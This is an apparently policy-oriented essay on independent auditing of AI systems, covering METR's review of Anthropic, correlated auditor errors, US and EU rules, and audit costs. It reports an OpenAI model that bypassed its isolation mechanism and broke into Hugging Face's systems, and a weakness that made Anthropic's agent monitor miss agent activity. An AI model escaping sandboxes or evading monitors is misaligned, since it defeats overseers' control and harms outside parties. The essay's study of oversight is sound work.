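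The agreement gave readers some protection. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Earlier terms gave readers less protection. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the company's August risk report for METR. Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

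Access also revealed information the public would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

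Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that other researchers need to see the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators can't simply check a company's claims against a standard, and researchers need the evidence to develop one. Her argument applies strongly to METR's assessment, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see that evidence have to accept METR's interpretation.

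Publishing an evaluator's full report would be dangerous if the evidence included, for example, a way to steal a model. A second evaluator with no ties to the first could instead read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This would not help other researchers develop standards, but the public would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

### Programs that fail together

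An auditor with no financial or personal ties to a designer can still make the same mistakes as the designer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied a similar problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write it separately and then using the answer that most of the programs gave. If the programs failed independently, most of them would rarely be wrong at the same time.

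Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a separate reference program.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

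Several students mishandled the same special cases in the geometry because those parts of the problem were harder, not because they had copied one another. The experiment involved only students and a single problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere, but the explanation is general. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that whenever some cases are harder for everyone, people who work separately will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

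The same mathematics applies to a designer and an auditor who look for faults. If they have the same training, and so the same chance of missing any given fault, then

chance that both miss a fault = *m*² + *v*,

where *m* is their average chance of missing a fault and *v* is the variance of that chance from one fault to another. Suppose that each misses 5% of ordinary faults and 55% of difficult ones, and that a tenth of all faults are difficult. Each then misses 10% overall. If every fault were equally hard, both would miss 1% of them. In fact, both miss 3.25%.

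An auditor whose strengths differ from the designer's can do better than this without being more skilled overall. If she also misses 10% of all faults, but only 5% of those the designer finds difficult, the share that both miss falls to about 0.75%. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately using different methods can make joint failures rarer than they would be if the failures were independent.

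An auditor who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis could have repeated the company's analysis of its sepsis alert perfectly and confirmed its figures. The Michigan researchers found the alert's weakness because they defined sepsis differently. Shared tools carry a similar risk. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the tokens Anthropic gave it mostly for data analysis, so a systematic mistake by Anthropic's models could affect both the company's analysis and METR's check on it.

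Auditors must share some expertise with the developers to understand what they are examining. Chiodo wants an audit team to have an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody else could audit that role's work. A team could meet this requirement and still include people from other backgrounds, choose its own definitions and data, and run its analysis on another company's model.

### What would make auditors more independent

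Central funding deals most directly with who pays the auditor. AI companies could pay a compulsory levy into a pool that a public body would use to hire auditors. The evidence from Gujarat is good, but it supports central funding only in combination with random assignment, back-checks and adequate fees. A pool that paid too little would encourage superficial work, as the plants' low fees did. The body that controlled the money could also favour auditors who suited it or the government.

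When there are few qualified auditors, random assignment could draw from a short list that excludes anyone with a serious conflict of interest. Even a random draw from three firms would prevent a company from picking the most lenient one.

Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties to be compulsory, along with standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Avani Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) calls for assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work and to have the quality of that work independently reviewed. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it could gain from rules that require accredited assessors. Still, she makes a good point that assessors should not judge company controls they helped design.

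Disclosure alone is weak, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Public disclosure by a professional auditor may work better, because regulators and rivals can use the information. But a patient who learns that a software company paid its auditor still doesn't know how far to discount the report.

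Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, to limit the influence of loyalty on audits. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company can't keep its audit firm if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit while at that firm within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, so that a developer's former employee can't immediately audit old colleagues. Such a rule can exclude needed expertise in a young field, where many of the best-qualified people have worked at the same few companies. A ban limited to audits of a person's former employer would lose less expertise than a ban on all audit work.

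Even the body that supervises auditors needs to protect its inspection plans, because a surprise check is of little use if the auditor knows about it in advance. The accounting firm KPMG hired former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and used the board's confidential information to learn which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

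Brundage and colleagues propose a similar auditor of auditors for AI, a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This invites the question of who would check that body, and so on without end. But each layer can be much smaller than the one below it. A false report doesn't pay when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *g*,

where *g* is what the auditor gains from the report, *q* the chance of a back-check, *d* the chance that a back-check exposes the falsehood, and *L* the auditor's loss if it does. With a gain of $5,000, a 20% chance of a back-check and a 90% chance of exposure, a loss of about $28,000 is enough. The supervisors need to repeat only a fifth of the work, provided that auditors can't predict which fifth.

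This calculation covers only auditors who know they are misreporting. A penalty won't help an auditor find a fault they honestly missed, and a back-checker who uses the same test will probably miss it too. To catch such faults, the back-checker would have to repeat some of the audit using a different method.

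## What governments require and can enforce

The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model could publish their findings, but only Epic and its customers could act on them. A law meant to change this must specify who sets the standard, who judges whether a system meets it, and who can stop the system's use.

The table lists the main arrangements in the United States and the European Union, roughly in order of how much they leave to the designer.

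| Arrangement | Who judges | Who sees the result | Who can stop use | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (frontier AI) | The company and an auditor it hires | A committee of the company's board | The company | None | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (frontier AI) | The company | The public sees summaries; the state also gets incident reports | The company | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
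| Illinois SB 315 (frontier AI) | An auditor the company hires | The public and the state, with redactions | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act (large online platforms) | An auditor the platform hires | The European Commission in full; the public with redactions | The Commission can order changes; a court can suspend the service | Up to 6% of yearly worldwide revenue | In force |
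| EU AI Act, self-assessed high-risk systems | The provider | National authorities, on request | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher | From December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, externally assessed systems | An approved outside body | That body and national authorities | Both, since the body can refuse a certificate | As above | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
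| US bank models | The bank's validators, then a public supervisor | The supervisor | The supervisor | Orders and fines | In force; guidance revised in April 2026 |
| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA; the public sees a summary | The FDA | Seizure, fines, prosecution | In force |

The states' fixed penalties look too small to deter a large company by themselves. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of sales, while a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. If skipping a safety test saves the company $50 million, a $1 million fine won't change its decision, even if the company is certain to be fined. However, states can fine a company for several violations, and bad publicity may cost it more than the fines.

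### The White House accord

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
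2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

American public companies check their accounts in much the same way. But a public board inspects accounting firms and can ban them, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord is voluntary and has no comparable inspections or penalties.

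The accord set no dates, but the White House published some in December. According to Stan, each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene its board committee. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards exist. They could use the time to press for strict standards, but each company will write its own.

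Several of the accord's practices were already in place and had sometimes failed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, after bypassing a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The accord's main addition is therefore an outside check on whether such mechanisms work.

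A federal task force is following up. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February to settle how the government should handle the technology. It is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

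### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 is compulsory, but each company still writes its own standard. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, for example, how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and manage risks from models that only their own staff use. They must follow the framework and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

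The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. A promise to "consider outside input where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to hold back every model until two outside teams have tested it. The law limits this problem somewhat, because a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and outsiders can compare companies' promises.

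Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A California Assembly analysis shows that, before passing the bill, legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. As a result, a company need not report the theft of its model's weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be reportable only if it hurt someone, did catastrophic damage, or involved the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The state may therefore never hear about near misses, from which it could learn how to prevent something worse.

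SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection would not cover a researcher who reported the danger only to an outside evaluator such as METR.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. Neither law gives the state power to stop a release.

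*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best defence of disclosure as a first step. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Laws like SB 53 give governments evidence for better rules later. The report accepts that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. The argument is good, provided that companies report enough for lawmakers to learn from.

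### Audits that the law requires

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking.

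Lawyers disagree about what the auditor must check. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reads the audit as covering only the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Latham & Watkins; Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reads it as covering all the developer's duties under the law. On the narrower reading, an auditor might never check whether the developer reported its incidents.

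The developer must publish the report and send it to the state, but it may first remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material. DLA Piper finds that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. The attorney general may therefore have to rely on a report the company has edited when deciding whether to investigate it. The law also bars developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they have paid a fee and filed a disclosure statement, a requirement that resembles a licence, although the statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

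The EU's Digital Services Act leaves platforms less control over the process. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks such as harm to children or to elections, including risks from the algorithms that choose what people see. They must also hire an auditor every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. The platform may leave some information out of the public version of the report, but the European Commission gets the complete one.

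The European Commission can enforce the Digital Services Act without relying on audits because it has the power to investigate platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for misleading account verification marks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. It had opened that investigation in 2023, almost a year before platforms published their first audits.

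### Who may call themselves an auditor

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes three recent state laws on auditors' qualifications. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for outside AI auditors. The state's AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for the California ones.

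A registry lets customers identify an auditor, while a licence can also require proof of competence. Neither guarantees a good audit. Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed when they approved Enron's accounts. A ban on unregistered auditors could do harm if officials applied it to researchers such as Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested companies' software without being hired.

### The EU AI Act

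The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems but lets most providers judge whether they have met them. A company that sells software for sorting job applications first checks that its quality management system meets the act's requirements. It then compares its technical documentation with the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that it developed and monitors the software as documented. If the software passes these checks, the company signs a declaration and adds the CE mark to show buyers that the product meets EU rules. Nobody outside the company has to review the documentation before the software goes on sale.

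Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. A provider that has fully applied the official European technical standards can assess its own system instead. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the provider's quality management and documentation, and can ask for the training data and run its own tests. AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices, goes through the usual procedure for that product.

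The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as plants in Gujarat once chose their pollution auditors. Relying on such bodies has already proved dangerous under European product law. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone, although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. PIP hid the silicone from TÜV's inspectors, and French officials discovered it in 2010. The EU has since required surprise visits to makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

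National authorities can demand a provider's documentation after a system goes on sale, and can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. As with New York City's hiring law, the company first decides whether the rules apply. It may decide that its system is exempt because, for example, the system does only a narrow procedural task. But an EU authority can overrule that decision, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

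These duties have not started. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

The act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. Developers of these models assess the risks themselves, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. No American state law in the table gives officials that power.

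### Effective challenge in banks

American bank supervisors let banks check their own models and then examine how well they did it. In their 2011 guidance, the supervisors asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts with the standing to get a model changed. These experts need a reason to be critical, so their pay shouldn't depend on approving the model. The supervisors replaced the guidance in April 2026 but kept this idea.

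Suppose a validator finds that a loan model understates risk for seasonal workers. A bank supervisor can read her report, ask what the bank changed, and check whether managers have repeatedly ignored objections. The guidance is not binding, but supervisors can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and fine it if it doesn't.

The internal check failed at JPMorgan Chase in January 2012, nine months after the original guidance came out, when the bank's reviewers approved a flawed new model of how much one trading unit might lose. The model roughly halved the estimated risk. The bank later found that the reviewers had been under pressure to approve it quickly. It also found that a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made every change look half as large as it was. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year, and regulators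 fined the bank about $920 million over the affair.

The supervisors did not prevent the loss, though they could punish the bank and demand better controls. They depend on the bank's staff for information, much as the Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing's staff when it reviewed the 737 MAX. Effective challenge therefore works best when supervisors sometimes examine a model themselves instead of only reading what the validators wrote.

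### Approval before use

Regulation leaves the least to the designer for medical devices, because many can't be sold in the United States until the FDA authorizes them. For the riskiest devices, the maker must provide evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. For most devices that use AI, the maker only has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new one less safe or effective.

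Comparing each new product with an earlier one can let standards slip. Suppose a scanner's software finds 90% of tumours, and the FDA accepts a successor that finds 88% as close enough. If each new product is two points worse than the one before, the fifth successor will find only 80%, although every comparison looked acceptable. The FDA can guard against this by asking for comparisons with the best products. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, recommended replacing this comparison-based route because it generally doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective.

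Software also changes after approval. A maker can now ask the FDA to approve a plan that states what it will change, how it will test the new version and what results that version must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need another review.

Even this system has gaps. American law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA review. In 2024 another company, Prenosis, obtained FDA authorisation for software that also estimates sepsis risk.

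Members of Congress have proposed similar powers over frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, while the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills has become law. Frontier models would be harder to approve than medical devices. An FDA reviewer can check whether a scanner finds tumours, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test.

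### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

Governments are not always careful with the algorithmic systems they use themselves. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines public spending and management, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. The auditors checked each algorithm against basic requirements on responsibility, data, privacy and computer security. Three of the nine met all of them.

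The police used one of the six to predict where crimes were likely to happen but did not check it for bias. Another, run by an outside supplier, assessed the quality of passport photographs. The government office that relied on it could not verify for itself that it worked properly, so the office might not have known if the system rejected good photographs of people with darker skin more often.

Nine algorithms are too few to estimate how often such problems occur, and an algorithm can meet basic requirements and still make poor decisions. But the Court's legal right to information let it find faults that outsiders could hardly have seen. It could only report them to parliament and leave ministers to respond, because it had no power to order the police to stop using their system.

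A follow-up in 2024 suggests that the first audit did not lead the government to manage its use of AI properly. The Court asked 70 public organisations about AI and counted 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. The two audits examined different systems, so they can't show whether the original nine had improved.

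### Whether an industry can supervise itself

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed an AI standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that the idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his example. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it supervises.

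An industry body can hire people who understand the technology, and it can update its tests faster than a legislature can change a law. Companies may also show it secrets that they would not show a government. Its members have a reason to be strict with one another, since one company's disaster could damage them all.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect plants and reports the results to company executives. A public regulator with the power to shut plants backed the institute. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. After the regulator shut the plant in 1987, partly because operators had slept on duty, the institute's criticism helped to force out senior managers.

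The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a less encouraging precedent. Members promised to improve their environmental performance, but at first the programme did little to punish those that didn't. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme may not have caused this, since poor performers may have joined to improve their image, but it evidently did not ensure good performance.

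The law also requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so they can't leave to escape a penalty. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body without these features would resemble FINRA mainly in being funded by its industry. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour by itself, and that companies must also be required to fix the faults testers find. An industry body could do much of the testing, but a public authority should be able to reject the body's standards and stop a release that the body has wrongly approved.

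### Leaving frontier AI to voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges can argue that pledges take effect faster than laws. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. A pledge is also easier to revise if a test turns out to be useless. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, praised them for accepting that responsibility. The accord leaves room for later laws, so it could serve as a trial of rules that Congress might adopt.

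However, a pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and only for as long as they choose. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers are not among the six signatories. AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their earlier pledges to the White House, as far as outsiders could check. In *White House working group on AI* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called earlier White House plans for government testing a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

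The accord is also weakest when a company's managers already know about a danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, another internal team might only have produced another warning. The board committee could have overruled the executives, but its members would also have been directors of a company that stood to lose from a delay.

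Some of the companies want more than pledges. Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", and in September OpenAI backed an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. Large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford, so their support doesn't prove a bill is good. But a careful company also has an honest reason to prefer a law, because it would make rivals wait too.

Companies can make voluntary pledges quickly, which makes the pledges useful until laws take effect but doesn't justify going without laws. The pledges would be more useful if companies published their auditors' conclusions, because lawmakers could then see which controls worked.

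## What checks cost and when trust is enough

Even a good outside check takes money and time, and critics say formal checking can also make an organisation worse at its job. If they are right, outside checks may add too little to justify their cost for many systems, which is the third premise in the case for relying on designers.

### Getting good at being audited

Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997) that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits often change organisations for the worse. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. According to LSE's summary of his research, supervision by regulators and organisations' own controls replaced direct government. Organisations adopted numerical performance measures so that auditors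 could inspect them, and the measures changed how people worked.

Suppose auditors judge an AI company's safety team by how many tests it runs and what share of reported faults it closes within 30 days. The team can improve both figures by running many easy tests and marking difficult faults as "accepted", which improves its audit results without making the company's models safer.

The IBM Center for The Business of Government applied Power's ideas to algorithms in a 2020 magazine article. In its example, a developer notices that a loan model favours some groups and adjusts the settings until the model performs well for everyone in the test data. The developer never asks why the data produced the bias, so the bias may return when the bank lends to different people.

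In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power looks at the audit trail, the records from which an auditor can reconstruct what people did. He argues that keeping these records shapes the habits of the people who keep them, which helps explain why auditing continues to grow despite much criticism.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpted from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that accountability systems can damage the professional judgement they are meant to check. Police officers prepared fewer cases because each one required so much paperwork. Schools had a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers, and hospitals to favour whatever shortened waiting lists fastest, even if other patients needed treatment more. She also warns that people who expect everything they write to become public "may massage the truth". An engineer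 who knows that auditors will read her messages might stop putting her doubts in writing, and written doubts were some of the best evidence about the 737 MAX.

O'Neill was mostly describing British public services, where the government set targets for teachers and nurses who already wanted to help their pupils and patients. Engineers at a software company also face sales deadlines, so removing outside checks would not necessarily leave them free to follow their professional judgement. Her evidence on trust is weaker. She pointed out that reported mistrust rose while accountability grew, but she also doubted that people really trusted less, and scandals could have caused both trends.

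O'Neill wanted to improve accountability rather than abolish it. Under what she called "intelligent accountability", organisations would have some freedom to govern themselves, and would explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge them. In her 2009 lecture, she added that systems which produce poor or unintelligible evidence "do not earn their keep".

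The criticism applies best to audits that measure what is convenient instead of what matters. In Gujarat, auditors measured the pollution itself. Nobody can measure an AI company's safety so directly, but auditors can change their tests from year to year, study a few decisions in depth and question the people who made them. Such audits are closer to what O'Neill wanted, but they cost more than a checklist and make companies harder to compare.

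### Audit-washing

An audit can also do harm by making a bad system look good. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing". A company gets credit for behaving responsibly even though the audit was too narrow, too friendly or too vague to show that it did.

The paper gives the example of Google, which had to submit outside assessments of its privacy programme under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. One assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against Google several times during the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken wiretapping laws. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so it can pass and still break the law.

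A lenient audit can mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose that 80% of hiring tools are sound and the rest are harmful, and that an auditor passes 95% of the sound tools and 90% of the harmful ones. A pass then raises the chance that a tool is sound from 80% to only 81%. But an employer who believes that the auditor catches 90% of harmful tools will put the chance at 97%. If the employer skips its own checks as a result, the audit has made harm more likely.

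Meta's civil rights audit is a less clear case. The company, then called Facebook, commissioned it in 2018 after pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In July 2020 the auditors published an 89-page report that called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. The German Marshall Fund still sees a risk of audit-washing, because the audit followed no established standard and nobody could enforce its recommendations. However, such a critical report gave Facebook little false credit. The main problem was that the company could decide how much to change.

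To guard against audit-washing, the German Marshall Fund wants every audit to make clear who did it, what they examined, why, and how. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that each evaluation also produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations. An employer could then see, for instance, that an audit of a hiring tool had covered sex and race but not disability.

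Such statements won't help people who see only a badge on a website, so regulators could forbid companies from advertising a pass without stating its main limitations. Lawmakers also need to be careful about what they offer companies in return for an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if, for example, a superficial audit shielded a company from lawsuits.

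### Delay, secrets, scarce experts and small firms

Delaying a system that works can lead to deaths. Suppose new hospital software would prevent two deaths a month. A three-month review would then lead to six deaths. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the software has a hidden fault that would kill 50 people before anyone noticed. Releasing it without a review would lead to 10 deaths on average (20% of 50), while a review that was sure to find the fault would lead to 4.8 (80% of 6). The hospital could reduce the harm from waiting by starting on a few wards.

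Some useful checks are quick. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it.

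METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. That visit also showed the limits of a short investigation. The evaluators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI said the break-in had slowed its development of new models, so skipping checks may not save a company time.

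Companies also worry that evaluators in their offices may overhear secrets in conversations unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a rival. With strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

Legal exposure is harder to avoid. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one may create evidence against itself, a risk other companies can avoid by refusing. Brundage and colleagues worry that the cost of audits could also put responsible companies at a disadvantage if their rivals don't take part. Both problems are reasons to require assessments of every company that poses the same kind of risk. Charnock and colleagues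 also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. These would ease companies' fears but also let them withhold bad results, as some New York employers did with their bias audits.

Experts are scarce too. Evaluators who spend a month inside one company can't spend it testing another company's model. This shortage is a good reason not to demand a deep audit of every algorithmic system, since auditors would have to rush and many of the results would be worthless. But the few available experts can prevent the most harm by auditing the most dangerous systems, so the shortage is a weak reason to exempt those.

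Audits are a heavy burden on small firms because much of the cost doesn't depend on a firm's size. The US Government Accountability Office found that in 2004 the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for the largest. Congress later exempted small companies from one of the audits that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had introduced. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that verifying an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000 would cost its supplier €3,000 to €7,500, or about 2% to 4% of the system's value. Nobody had yet done such checks under the AI Act, so the real cost could be quite different.

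Exempting small firms from checks works well when only large firms can do serious harm. It works badly for something like patient-alert software, which a company with ten employees might sell to 40 hospitals. The hospitals could split the cost of a $50,000 audit, paying $1,250 each, although each would still need to test the software on its own patients.

### When a check pays

Comparing a check's price with the harm it prevents leaves out the cost of false alarms. A fuller rule is that a check pays when

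*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*,

where

- *p* is the chance that the system has a serious fault,
- *d* is the chance that the check finds the fault,
- *L* is the loss the fault would cause,
- *c* is the cost of the check,
- *f* is the chance that the check raises a false alarm about a sound system, and
- *D* is the cost of a false alarm, such as a month's needless delay.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the average cost of false alarms, which can happen only if the system is sound.

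Suppose that a hospital's new software has a 2% chance of a serious fault that would cause a loss of $10 million. A $50,000 audit has a 60% chance of finding the fault. It also has a 5% chance of condemning sound software, which would cost $200,000. Then

benefit = 0.02 × 0.6 × $10,000,000 = $120,000

cost = $50,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $59,800

The audit is worth buying. If the fault would cause a loss of only $1 million, the benefit falls to $12,000, which is less than the audit costs. The audit breaks even at a loss of just under $5 million.

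The quality of the audit matters as well as its price. An auditor who condemned 40% of sound systems would raise the total cost to $128,400, which is more than the benefit. The kind of paperwork that Power and O'Neill criticise would also push the cost above the benefit. If the designer's staff spent $80,000 worth of time preparing records for the auditor, the total cost would be $139,800, although the auditor would still charge only $50,000.

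Trusting the designer is often enough, as when a shop uses software to reorder its own stock. Even a free audit could be a waste if its false alarms kept interrupting a useful service.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that someone repairs any fault the check finds. Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this for frontier AI in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings of significant risk in these reports. For 154 of these findings (86%), they found no public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding.

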